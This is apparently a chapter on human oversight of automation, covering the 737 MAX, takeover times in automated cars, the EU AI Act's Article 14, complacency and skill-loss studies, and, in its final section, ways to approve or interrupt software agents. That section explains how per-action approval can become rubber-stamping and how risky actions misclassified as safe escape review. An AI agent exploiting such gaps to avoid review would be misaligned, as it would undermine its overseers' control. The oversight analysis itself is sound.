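In its safety assessment of MCAS, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognize an unwanted trim movement, act immediately to relieve the force on the column, and follow the procedure they had learned. In simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabilizer as MCAS would but did not simulate the false sensor reading behind the movement, so the test pilots did not have to deal with a stall warning and conflicting speed readings at the same time. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots.

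The pilots' actions mattered too. Under the revised procedure, they could relieve the forces with the thumb switches before cutting the power, and the Ethiopian crew could have reduced thrust. US and French investigators later objected that Ethiopia's final report did not adequately cover the crew's performance. But only one of the three crews that faced this fault landed safely. An override is a poor basis for a safety assessment if it works only when pilots take the right steps in the right order during a continuous stall warning.

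The *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes the repairs. New software automatically stops any unintended nose-down trim that a crew could not easily correct by hand. Pilots must practice handling runaway trim and several alerts at once, and the new procedure lets them silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker. With these changes, EASA accepted the force needed to turn the trim wheel. Better training helped, but the software change was probably more important because it limited how large a problem the pilots could have to handle.

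### How long drivers take

A conditionally automated car drives itself, and the person may look away from the road but must take over when asked, usually within seconds. Engineers call this Level 3, on a scale for cars that is separate from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, and the averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car would travel about 98 meters in the average time and more than 700 meters in the longest.

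Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a device or looking at something else, and when the warning used sound or vibration instead of only a light. They were also faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age. Takeover times also varied more in conditions where the average was slower, so a design that slows the typical driver is likely to slow the slowest drivers even more.

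Three seconds may be too short for some drivers even when the average takeover time is 2.7 seconds. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages they pooled. Suppose 19 drivers take over in 3 seconds and one takes 15. The average is 3.6 seconds, but 5% of the drivers would miss a ten-second limit. They also point out that the participants knew they were in an experiment, and that the analysis measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well.

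Drivers given more time to take over generally took longer and did it better, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025), a review of later research. A short takeover time may therefore reflect an alarming situation more than a good design. In a 2017 simulator experiment with no emergency, Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over.

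Reported takeover times also depend on how takeover time is defined. Suppose a camera fails, and the warning sounds 2 seconds later. The driver looks up 1 second after the warning, takes the wheel after 3 seconds, first steers correctly after 6 and holds the lane steadily from 28. One researcher might report a takeover time of 3 seconds, measured from the warning to hands on the wheel, and another 28 seconds, measured from the warning to steady driving. In a 2014 study, Merat and colleagues found that drivers took even longer, about 35 to 40 seconds, to stabilize their steering.

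### The ten-second transition demand

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, sets rules for cars that keep their lane without supervision. It originally covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. When the driver must take over, the car issues a transition demand. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk maneuver, normally at least ten seconds after the demand starts. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, aiming to brake no harder than 4 meters per second squared.

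At 130 km/h, with no response from the driver and no slowing before the fallback begins, the sequence is:

| Seconds after the demand | What happens | Distance traveled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The demand begins | 0 m |
| 4 at the latest | The warning becomes stronger and includes vibration | 144 m |
| 10 | The fallback begins | 361 m |
| 19 | The car stops | 524 m |

The car has to keep driving safely for at least ten seconds after asking for help. Before an event it can anticipate, such as the end of the motorway, it must ask early enough to stop in time if the driver doesn't respond. Some faults make ten seconds of safe driving impossible, so the regulation lets the car begin the fallback immediately after a severe failure. The car must also brake or steer to avoid an imminent collision without waiting for the driver.

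The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available, using signs such as blinking, head movements and use of the controls. If the car does not find at least two kinds of evidence of this within 30 seconds, it gives a warning, then issues a transition demand no more than 15 seconds later. It also issues a transition demand if the driver unfastens the seat belt.

To confirm a takeover during a transition demand, the car can check that the driver is holding the wheel and looking at the road before it turns off automated driving. A driver can also take over by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. A light touch on the wheel is not enough, which guards against an accidental takeover like the one that brought down the Eastern jet. The car also records transition demands and changes of control, so investigators can tell whether the driver or the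 system was in control.

Ten seconds is ample for the average driver in the pooled studies, but too short for the slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment. The limit is workable because, with the fallback, a slow response usually leads to a controlled stop instead of a crash. But a car stopped in a motorway lane is a hazard. The amended regulation allows suitably equipped cars to change lanes during the fallback maneuver, for example to reach the hard shoulder.

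The regulation remains in force in late 2026, and in January a UN working party agreed on a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general. Mercedes-Benz won the first approval under Regulation 157 in 2021 and later raised its system's top speed in Germany from 60 to 95 km/h. In January 2026, after weak demand, the company left the system out of its revised S-Class and concentrated on driver assistance that needs constant human supervision. China, meanwhile, had approved its first two Level 3 cars in December 2025, with limits of 50 and 80 km/h on particular roads.

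Returning to supervised driving avoids the formal handover but does not solve the takeover problem. A supervising driver has to notice the machine's mistakes and is not guaranteed any warning, let alone ten seconds of it. In 1951, Fitts and colleagues advised against giving people this kind of monitoring job.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has written a general version of the override into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, including many of those used in hiring, credit and policing. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

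- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the Act makes some exceptions for police and border control. The Act also requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

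The cutout switches on the 737 MAX would have been a poor stop button by Article 14's "in a safe state" standard, because they stopped the machine but left the aircraft badly out of trim. This is only a comparison, because Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft or cars, which have separate EU approval rules.

The article requires an ability but sets no test for it, which is a weakness. It doesn't specify a response time, a minimum share of errors that people must catch, or a number of trials. A recruiter with an "override" button and ten seconds for each application might seem to satisfy the wording, although a regulator could object because the article requires oversight to be effective. Technical standards could supply some of these details.

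An amendment to the Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, giving providers more time to prepare, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys.

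### Testing with injected faults

In a fault-injection test, the tester deliberately makes part of the system fail and watches what the machine and the person do. The tester should inject the cause of a failure, not just its most obvious symptom. For MCAS, that would have meant feeding the aircraft a false sensor reading and letting it set off all the resulting alerts, instead of only moving the stabilizer.

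The fault should come without warning, after the system has run normally for long enough that people settle into their usual habits. A test of a Level 3 car might last an hour, with the lane camera failing at an unpredictable moment. Some participants should be watching a film, typing a message or feeling drowsy, because the car allows them to look away or because real drivers will do these things anyway. The tester should also include people who have little experience with the system and people who are not as strong as the average test pilot.

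A takeover test can properly surprise each person only once. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers respond faster after a previous takeover, so six trials from each of ten people will probably show faster responses than one trial from each of 60. Testing 60 people once each costs more, but it is closer to real driving, where a driver may go months without a transition demand.

The tester should time every stage of the takeover, from the fault to the warning, then to the first look, the first correct action, and steady control, because these times show what to repair. If drivers look up within a second but take ten more to choose an action, a louder alarm will not help much, but a clearer display might. The tester should also record wrong actions, since a fast response to the wrong problem can do more harm than a slow one.

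Ending a takeover test too early can hide the most serious fault. A test of MCAS that ended when the pilot pressed the thumb switch would have counted as a success, because the system did not start again for another five seconds. Testers should leave the person in control for much longer than any automatic reset takes. They should also try the override in the worst physical conditions, such as high speed and heavy loads on the controls.

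Someone other than the designer should repeat the important tests. When EASA's pilots flew several of Boeing's failure scenarios in a simulator, some results differed from the expected results in Boeing's documents. Boeing had also allowed half a second for pilots to recognize certain autopilot faults near the ground. EASA found too little evidence for that figure and used one second instead, which raised the lowest height at which pilots may use the autopilot.

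A small test cannot show that failures are rare. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 60 independent trials is

(1 − p)⁶⁰

The chance of seeing no failures in 60 trials, (1 − p)^60, equals 5% when the true failure rate p is about 4.9%. A perfect score in 60 trials therefore allows a true failure rate of nearly 5% at 95% confidence. In a fleet with 1,000 takeovers a day, that could mean up to 49 daily failures. After a perfect score, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Showing a rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and below 0.1% about 3,000. A single failure in 60 trials raises the limit to about 7.7%.

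These limits apply only to people and conditions like those in the test. Few organizations can afford to surprise 3,000 people in a simulator, but they can run the machine's part of the takeover thousands of times without anyone present. It therefore makes sense to use the human trials to learn how people fail and roughly how often, and to rely on the fallback for the remaining failures. After release, the operator can keep counting real takeovers, including slow ones that caused no harm.

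### If nobody responds

Every takeover request needs a time limit and a fallback that starts when the time runs out. If 5% of people do not respond, the fallback fails 1% of the time, and the two failures are independent, both will occur in about one takeover request in 2,000 (0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005). If they are not independent, the rate could be much higher. For example, a car may request a takeover because its camera has failed, when the fallback needs the same camera to stay in the lane. Testers should therefore run the fallback with the original fault still present and a participant who does nothing.

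The right fallback depends on which state is safe:

| Machine | A reasonable fallback | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Crane | Stop and hold the load | A stationary load is usually safe |
| Car | Slow down and stop, off the road if possible | Stopping in traffic is dangerous but safer than driving blind |
| Aircraft | Keep flying and land automatically | It cannot stop in the air |
| Claims software | Hold the claim and alert another person | A short delay does little harm |
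| Pump giving a drug that sustains blood pressure | Continue at the last confirmed rate and call another nurse | Stopping the drug could kill the patient |

The machine should signal to other people what it is doing, as the car does with its hazard lights. It should also let a person who responds late take over safely, and clearly show them what has happened in the meantime. Once the fallback finishes, the machine should not resume the task until someone deliberately restarts it. The designer also has to consider what happens if many machines use the same fallback at once, as Waymo's taxis did in San Francisco.

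Some tasks have no safe fallback. For example, if an aircraft cannot land itself and its only pilot falls unconscious, nobody can land it. The designer then has to either provide a second person who can take over, as airlines do with two pilots, or keep the machine out of situations where it might need help that nobody can give.

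## Keeping people able to take over

A takeover that works in acceptance tests may fail five years later, even if nobody has altered the machine, because the people using it have rarely had to step in. They may miss a failure because they no longer check closely, notice it but have lost track of what the system is doing, or understand the situation but no longer have the skill to do the task. Each of these problems needs its own remedy, because a louder alarm doesn't restore lost skill, and practice at hand flying is little use to a pilot who never notices that the autopilot has switched off.

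### Missed failures

Wiener and Curry use the 1972 crash of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami as their example of a failure to monitor. The crew had left the autopilot flying at 2,000 feet while the captain and first officer struggled to reassemble the landing gear light's bulb fitting, which they had pulled out to check. The crew never noticed that they were losing height, though they had working instruments, a view outside on a clear night and the chime. A radar operator in Miami also saw the descent and radioed a question, but it was ambiguous.

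The Boeing 707 that lost 30,000 feet over the Atlantic had a similar failure with a better outcome. Its crew still had the skill to recover from a steep spiral, but they noticed the problem very late. Wiener and Curry remark that autopilots tend to fail "gracefully", so gently that the crew may not notice until the aircraft is far outside its limits.

Experiments confirm that quiet failures are harder to catch. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews research on how people detect failures, including a 1968 study of simulated landing approaches. Pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot simply stopped controlling the aircraft, but only 5 of 216 in which it slowly steered off course. Without a warning light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to notice that the autopilot had stopped and 7.2 seconds to notice that it was steering off course. In a 1997 experiment, all 24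 pilots responded to a sudden uncommanded roll within 5 seconds, but when the instrument that shows the aircraft's attitude drifted slowly, responses took between 13 seconds and more than 4 minutes.

### Controllers against monitors

If people notice failures sooner when they do a task themselves, a designer has a reason to leave them some of the work. Two experiments from 1977 had different results on whether people do notice sooner.

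Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, varied how much of a simulated landing the pilot flew by hand. According to Gawron, 15 professional pilots took part and could not see outside. Each flew both axes (side-to-side and up-and-down), only one, or neither. Pilots noticed failures significantly faster in an axis the autopilot was flying, and every failure they missed was in an axis they were flying by hand. Their workload was lowest when they only monitored.

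Wickens and Kessel (1977) used a simpler task in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*. Five students in basic flight training followed a moving target on a screen with a cursor. In some trials they steered the cursor with a joystick, and in others they watched a simulated autopilot, which the experimenters had adjusted to make errors about as large as each student's own. At random moments the computer changed how the cursor responded to the controls, and the students pulled a trigger when they noticed. They responded significantly faster when they were steering.

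The students were not more accurate while steering, however. When they had no other task, they detected on average about 48% of the changes while steering and 69% while watching. They also gave slightly more false alarms while watching. Wickens and Kessel combined detections and false alarms into a single score and judged the students only slightly less accurate while steering. In their later experiments, which Gawron also reviews, people who steered were both faster and more accurate.

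The kind of failure probably explains much of the disagreement. Wickens and Kessel changed how the cursor responded, so students who were steering had to move the joystick differently and could feel that something was wrong. In the landing experiments, the failures pushed the aircraft off its path, which pilots could feel much less through the controls. Landing an aircraft by hand is also harder than following a target and leaves less attention for noticing faults. Rouse reached a similar conclusion in 1981, suggesting that controlling helps people notice failures if it gives them direct clues and they are not too busy to use them.

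Later evidence weakened the idea that people detect failures through their hands. Gawron recounts that Kessel and Wickens removed the joystick's resistance, expecting this to make failures harder to notice, but performance did not get worse. People can also adjust to a change so smoothly that they never notice it, so a designer cannot assume that a person who keeps doing a task will notice its failures. Hand control is most likely to help when a fault changes how the machine responds, especially if an autopilot would hide the fault by correcting for it, as happened on the China Airlines 747.

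### Complacency

Complacency means checking a machine too little because it has usually been right. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) presented what they called the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. In a flight simulation on a personal computer, forty people kept a target centered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the gauges and sometimes missed a fault.

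*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail the method for a version with 24 adults. There were 16 faults in every ten-minute period. The automation caught 14 of them in each period for some participants and 9 for others, and for the rest it alternated between 14 and 9. Participants had to catch whatever it missed, and each fault disappeared after 10 seconds.

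The people whose automation alternated soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those whose automation was constant caught far fewer, and it made no significant difference whether they had the good version or the bad one. The experimenters then switched the automation off without warning for the last 20 minutes. The people with constant automation improved but still did not catch up with the others. They had apparently formed an early opinion of the machine and stopped testing it.

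The low detection rate alone does not prove complacency. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a busy person should check a fairly reliable machine only occasionally, and will miss some failures even with the best possible schedule. In this experiment, someone who looked at the gauges once every 20 seconds would catch only half of the ten-second faults. But both groups did the same other tasks about equally well, so the people with constant automation could probably have checked more often without doing those tasks much worse.

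People detected faults very well when watching the gauges was their only task, regardless of how the automation behaved. In these experiments, therefore, people became complacent only when they had something else to do, as the crew near Miami had.

Wiener and Curry had suggested in 1980 that moderately reliable equipment might be worse for monitoring than very poor or very good equipment. People expect poor equipment to fail and get practice at dealing with it. Very good equipment rarely needs them. Moderately reliable equipment works often enough to seem trustworthy and fails often enough to do damage. Suppose a machine handles 1,000 cases:

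| Share the machine gets right | Its errors | Share of errors people miss | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 10% | 50 |
| 90% | 100 | 70% | 70 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 95% | About 1 |

With these invented figures, more errors get through when the machine improves from 50% to 90%, but a further improvement almost eliminates them. Wiener and Curry said only that the idea was plausible. The 1992 experiment found no difference between automation that caught 56% of faults and automation that caught 87.5%, but Gawron cites a later experiment in which people caught fewer failures as reliability rose. Neither result settles whether the middle of the range is worst, because that would also require testing nearly perfect and nearly useless machines.

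Automation can reduce the number of missed faults even when it makes people complacent. Suppose a machine catches 875 of 1,000 faults and a person catches 32% of the other 125, the rate in one of the earlier gauge-watching experiments. Together they miss 85, while a person working alone and catching 75% would miss 250. Complacency becomes dangerous when the machine stops completely, because a person who went on catching only 32% would miss 680.

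### A lost picture of the situation

People can notice a problem at once and still respond too late. Wiener and Curry quote reports of this from a cockpit newsletter. In one, an autopilot following a radio beam toward the runway pitched the nose sharply down at 500 feet because the beam had a bend in it. The pilot was fully aware of this but did not react until the aircraft was dangerously low. In another, an aircraft turned the wrong way over a checkpoint. The pilot saw the mistake immediately but did nothing until the aircraft had turned more than 45 degrees. The reports are too short to establish why, but the pilots may have needed time to work out what the autopilot was doing and whether to stop it.

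Someone who gives the commands has an advantage over someone who only watches, because they know what should happen next. Moray's (1980) review, *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, cites a study in which air traffic controllers found it less demanding to control an aircraft than to watch it on radar. A controller who has just told a pilot to turn can predict where the aircraft will be for many seconds, while one who is only watching has to keep working out what the pilot intends. Information about the traffic also fades quickly from memory. Moray cites a 1979 finding that people had lost 15% of it after 15 seconds.

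People dealing with one problem can lose track of everything else. Moray describes a strong tendency for supervisors to "lock up" once they begin working consciously on something abnormal, and to take in information from only a small part of the display. This may happen partly because a machine's readings are related. If a pump's pressure is low, it makes sense to look next at its valves and power supply, but a second fault elsewhere can then go unnoticed. A wrong diagnosis makes this worse because it directs attention to the wrong instruments, and people are reluctant to give up a diagnosis once they have one.

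Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the loss directly in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. The help ranged from advice to full automation. When the expert system failed, people who had been relying on full automation took longer to make decisions on their own. They had seen the relevant information but understood it less well. People who had kept more control over the decisions lost less understanding. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from working out answers to passively receiving them.

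Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). As machines did more of a task, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but people understood the situation less well and did worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when the machine went beyond analyzing information to choosing what to do. Researchers call this tradeoff the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller a tree is, the harder it falls.

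The finding gives designers a reason to let a machine analyze information freely but to think hard before letting it choose the action too. But it may not apply everywhere. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning reported finding no such trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control room simulator. Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested the lumberjack effect.

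The trade-off is well supported for people doing fairly simple tasks alone. Laboratory volunteers usually lack the colleagues, written procedures and years of training that a licensed crew has, so for a trained crew in a control room the trade-off is a reasonable worry that the designer should test for. A study that finds no harm from automation is reassuring about failures only if the automation fails during the study in a way that could expose the harm.

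### Lost skill

By 1980, people who trained pilots were seeing the loss of hand-flying skill that Fitts and colleagues had warned of. Wiener and Curry knew of no accident in which investigators had named it as a contributing factor. But when copilots on large, highly automated jets moved to smaller aircraft with simpler autopilots to become captains, their hand flying had noticeably deteriorated. One airline's training manager reported that good copilots became passive after only eight or nine months on the automated Lockheed L-1011. The airline doubled the time these copilots spent training on actual routes before they could command a Boeing 707.

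These are impressions from experienced trainers, unsupported by measurements of the same pilots before and after. The copilots were also learning both a different aircraft and a captain's job, which would make anyone look less capable for a while.

Casner, Geven and colleagues tested pilots' hand-flying and mental skills separately in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even when they said they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognizing a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered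 more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

The study tested pilots' current ability and did not follow them over time, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost to automation. But it suggests that "manual flying" is too broad a term for what pilots need to practice. A pilot who turns off the autopilot on a clear day but still follows a computer's steering commands practices the skill that seems to last and gets little practice at the one that seems to fade.

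### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Some of the first evidence on whether AI erodes professional skill comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

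*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. The study compared examinations the doctors did without AI in the three months before their centers introduced it with those they did without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Chance alone is an unlikely explanation for a drop of this size.

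The study was observational, and the patients in the two periods may have differed. For example, if doctors tended to use AI for higher-risk patients, they would find fewer adenomas in the remaining examinations even if their skill had not changed. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found a decline, but seasonal changes or other trends over the six months could also have contributed.

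A separate Norwegian trial, which began in 2021 and covered more examinations, found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across:

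| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their later detection rate was 36.3%, but the apparent lasting gain disappears once the analysis allows for which doctor did each examination. Three of the seven doctors, all with low detection rates, did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period, so they pulled the average down less than before.

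The two studies disagree less than their main findings suggest. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma after AI arrived were 0.69 times the odds before, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 0.89. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds ratio for polyps was 0.93, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12. A fall as large as the Polish estimate therefore looks unlikely in Norway, but a smaller one is possible. The AI also made no measurable difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors' results while they were using it, so they may have relied on it too little for its removal to affect them. The study conditions differed too, because the Polish doctors were working without AI at a time when their centers used it routinely, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether.

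The Norwegian trial was not randomized either, and 13 doctors are too few to represent the profession. For now, the Polish result is a good reason for hospitals to keep measuring how well doctors work without AI, but it does not establish that using AI makes them worse at it.

AI might also affect people who are still learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than doctors who trained without it. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in their ability could easily explain the result.

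### Fifteen guidelines from 1980

Wiener and Curry finished their paper with fifteen guidelines, which ICAO's *Operational Implications of Automation in Advanced Technology Flight Decks* (1992) reprinted twelve years later. ICAO is the United Nations agency for civil aviation. The guidelines fall roughly into five groups:

- Two ask designers to make the machine easy to understand and its settings easy to check. One crew had entered their starting latitude as north instead of south. Nobody noticed until after takeoff, and they had to turn back because they could not reset the navigation system in flight.
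- Three ask designers to allow for the way different pilots like to work, since pilots may leave a system off if they dislike how it does the job.
- Three concern workload. It should not rise so high that pilots have no time to monitor, or fall so low that they lose interest.
- Four concern alarms, which should be credible, specific and easy to verify, and should show how urgent the problem is.
- Three concern training, including training people to monitor and evaluating how well they do it.

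The guidelines came from accidents, incident reports and interviews, and Wiener and Curry warned that some of them conflict. Later experiments have tested a few of the ideas, while others still rest mainly on judgment:

| Remedy | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Manual practice | Simulator tests show that it helps people notice failures. As a way to preserve skill, it is mainly a recommendation |
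| Meaningful duties | A small experiment supports duties that are part of the main task |
| Planted test cases | Laboratory experiments support the principle |
| Fewer false alarms | Mixed. False alarms waste time but can also make people check more |
| Clearer displays and checks on settings | Mainly recommended, on the basis of accidents |

### Manual practice

Short periods of manual work have the most direct support as a way to help people notice failures. When Parasuraman, Mouloua and colleagues tested 18 non-pilots, ten minutes of watching the gauges without automation almost doubled the share of faults missed by the automation that people then caught. The study tested attention over a few hours, so it does not show how much practice pilots need to stay competent for years. Wiener and Curry's list of major unanswered questions included how fast skills fade and how often people must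 practice to keep them.

By 1980, many pilots were already turning off the autopilot regularly to stay in practice. Airlines later made such proficiency official policy. A 1990 Delta Air Lines statement, reprinted by ICAO, required pilots to be proficient at every level of automation and able to move between levels. ICAO also summarizes a survey of Boeing 757 pilots, whose most common complaint about their training was that it emphasized automation at the expense of basic knowledge and skills. Neither document includes a test of how much practice is enough.

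If Casner and colleagues are right about which skills fade, people should practice mental skills as well as manual ones. An airline could have pilots fly a simulator session without the map display, work out their own descent, or find a faulty instrument before the computer identifies it. An insurance office could have staff decide some claims from the original documents before they see the machine's answer.

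Practice on real work can harm people who may not benefit from it. Based on the Norwegian figures, less experienced doctors who did one in ten colonoscopies without AI would find polyps in about 0.8 fewer patients per 100 examinations (10 × 7.6% = 0.76). There would be no measurable loss for experienced doctors' patients. A hospital might therefore ask experienced doctors to work without AI regularly and have less experienced ones practice on recorded examinations, with AI still available for their patients.

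### Meaningful duties

Wiener and Curry advised that when automation leaves people with too little to do, they should be given meaningful duties that serve the main task, not "make-work". This condition matters because extra work can also cause people to miss failures. In the experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, people monitored very well when they had nothing else to do and poorly when they were also tracking a target and managing fuel. Changing a light bulb likewise took the Eastern crew's attention away from the aircraft's height.

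An experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier in 2000, which Gawron reviews, gives an example of a useful duty. Thirty maritime students diagnosed faults in a ship's systems with one of two computer aids. One aid diagnosed the fault automatically, while the other first required the student to enter readings from the affected systems. Both gave the same advice, but students with the fully automatic aid took more wrong actions. After the experimenters removed the aids, the students who had entered readings also worked through problems more systematically.

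The students were not experienced operators, and entering readings takes time that an emergency may not allow. But the result agrees with Endsley and Kiris's finding that people understand a situation better when they help work it out. In the insurance office, a clerk could record the date and amount of the loss before seeing the machine's assessment, which is more useful than clicking "confirm" every few minutes.

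In 1980, Moray suggested but did not test a different kind of help, in which the system tracks which instruments the operator is looking at and checks that the operator has not become stuck on a few of them. In the Eastern cockpit, such a system might have detected that nobody had looked at the altimeter for a minute.

### Planted test cases

In 1980 Wiener and Curry asked whether artificial signals would help or harm people who watch for rare events. Airport security now routinely uses such signals, a practice called threat image projection. The software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, then immediately shows the screener whether they caught or missed the test image. Screeners therefore see threats far more often than passengers actually bring them.

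A laboratory experiment shows why this might work. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. In later experiments by Wolfe and others, people missed fewer targets after short bursts in which targets were frequent and they got feedback. But people who expect more targets also report more that are not there.

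These experiments support the principle, but they do not show how many real weapons the method catches at airports. That is very hard to measure because nobody knows how many weapons screeners miss. The result for automation that alternated between good and poor performance also supports the principle, since people who had recently seen the machine do badly kept checking it. Planted cases can provide that experience without making the machine worse.

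Planted cases also let an employer measure how well people check. Suppose a machine decides 1,000 claims a month and gets 10 wrong, and a clerk reviews every decision. The clerk reports 6 errors, but nobody knows whether there were 6 in total or 60. If the office plants 50 wrong decisions and the clerk catches 30, the clerk's detection rate is about 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 72%. The 6 real errors the clerk reported then suggest that there were about 10. The planted cases also raise the share of wrong decisions from 1% to nearly 6%, which should make the clerk more alert.

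The estimate is reliable only if the planted cases are realistic. If they contain obvious mistakes, such as a claim dated next year, the clerk will catch nearly all of them and the office will overestimate how many subtler errors the clerk catches. The planted errors should copy mistakes the machine has actually made, and change as the machine changes. The office also has to remove every planted case before anyone pays it. In an aircraft or a hospital, where a false reading could prompt a dangerous response, planted failures generally belong in a simulator.

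### Fewer false alarms

When dangerous events are rare, most warnings from even a good alarm are false. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 landing approaches are dangerous, and an alarm detects all 10 but also sounds on 1% of the safe ones. Pilots will hear about 110 alarms, of which only 10 are real. If the designer cuts the false alarm rate to 0.1%, about half of the alarms will be real, and pilots will have much better reason to act on them immediately.

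Wiener and Curry say it has long been clear that people ignore alarms they have learned to distrust. They describe an airliner that approached too fast while its ground proximity warning sounded three times. The captain continued the approach, crossed the start of the runway 61 knots above the proper speed and ran off the far end, seriously injuring one person. Investigators blamed the captain's complete lack of awareness of the aircraft's speed and performance. They did not establish that earlier false alarms had taught the crew to ignore the warning.

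False alarms can even be useful. In another experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier, 39 maritime students checked the automated systems more often when some alarms were false, but they took longer to solve the problems. An annoying alarm may still be worth having. Pilots often complained about false alarms from the ground proximity warning system, but Wiener and Curry report that collisions with terrain fell dramatically after the United States required the system in 1974.

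Making an alarm less sensitive reduces false alarms but may also make it miss real dangers. It is better to add information, for example by comparing two sensors before sounding the alarm, or to give the pilot a quick way to check the alarm. Wiener and Curry recommended such checks because most people will try to verify an alarm if they think they have time.

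## Approving and interrupting software agents

Software agents edit files, run commands and fill in web forms. One request to fix a bug can lead to dozens of actions. Most are harmless, but one might delete data other people need. A person can supervise the agent by approving every action, by approving only the risky ones, or by letting it run and interrupting it when something looks wrong.

An agent that needs approval for every action is at level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation, so the person can take as long as they like over each decision. But they have to read a long series of mostly harmless commands to find a rare dangerous one, and the quickest way to get the work moving again is to click "approve".

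Approving only the risky actions gives the person less to read, but someone has to separate the risky actions from the safe ones, and a risky action mistaken for a safe one goes ahead without review. Letting the agent run without approval puts it at level 7 or above. The person then has to follow the work closely enough to notice a mistake and stop the agent before the damage becomes permanent.

The procedure for assigning authority task by task works here if the designer applies it to each kind of action, not to the agent as a whole. Version control, in the table below, is a system that keeps every saved version of a program's files:

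| Action | Can someone undo it? | Reasonable arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a project's files | There is nothing to undo | Let the agent run |
| Editing files under version control | Yes | Let the agent run and review the result |
| Running an unfamiliar program | Partly | Check it automatically or run it in isolation |
| Emailing a customer | No | Approve first |
| Deleting a company's database | Only from a backup | Approve first, after checking the backup |

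Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, sorts actions similarly when its automatic approval is on. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading and searching files need no review. Edits inside the project don't need review either, because the programmer can inspect them through version control. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go to an automated check.

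### Widening the time margin

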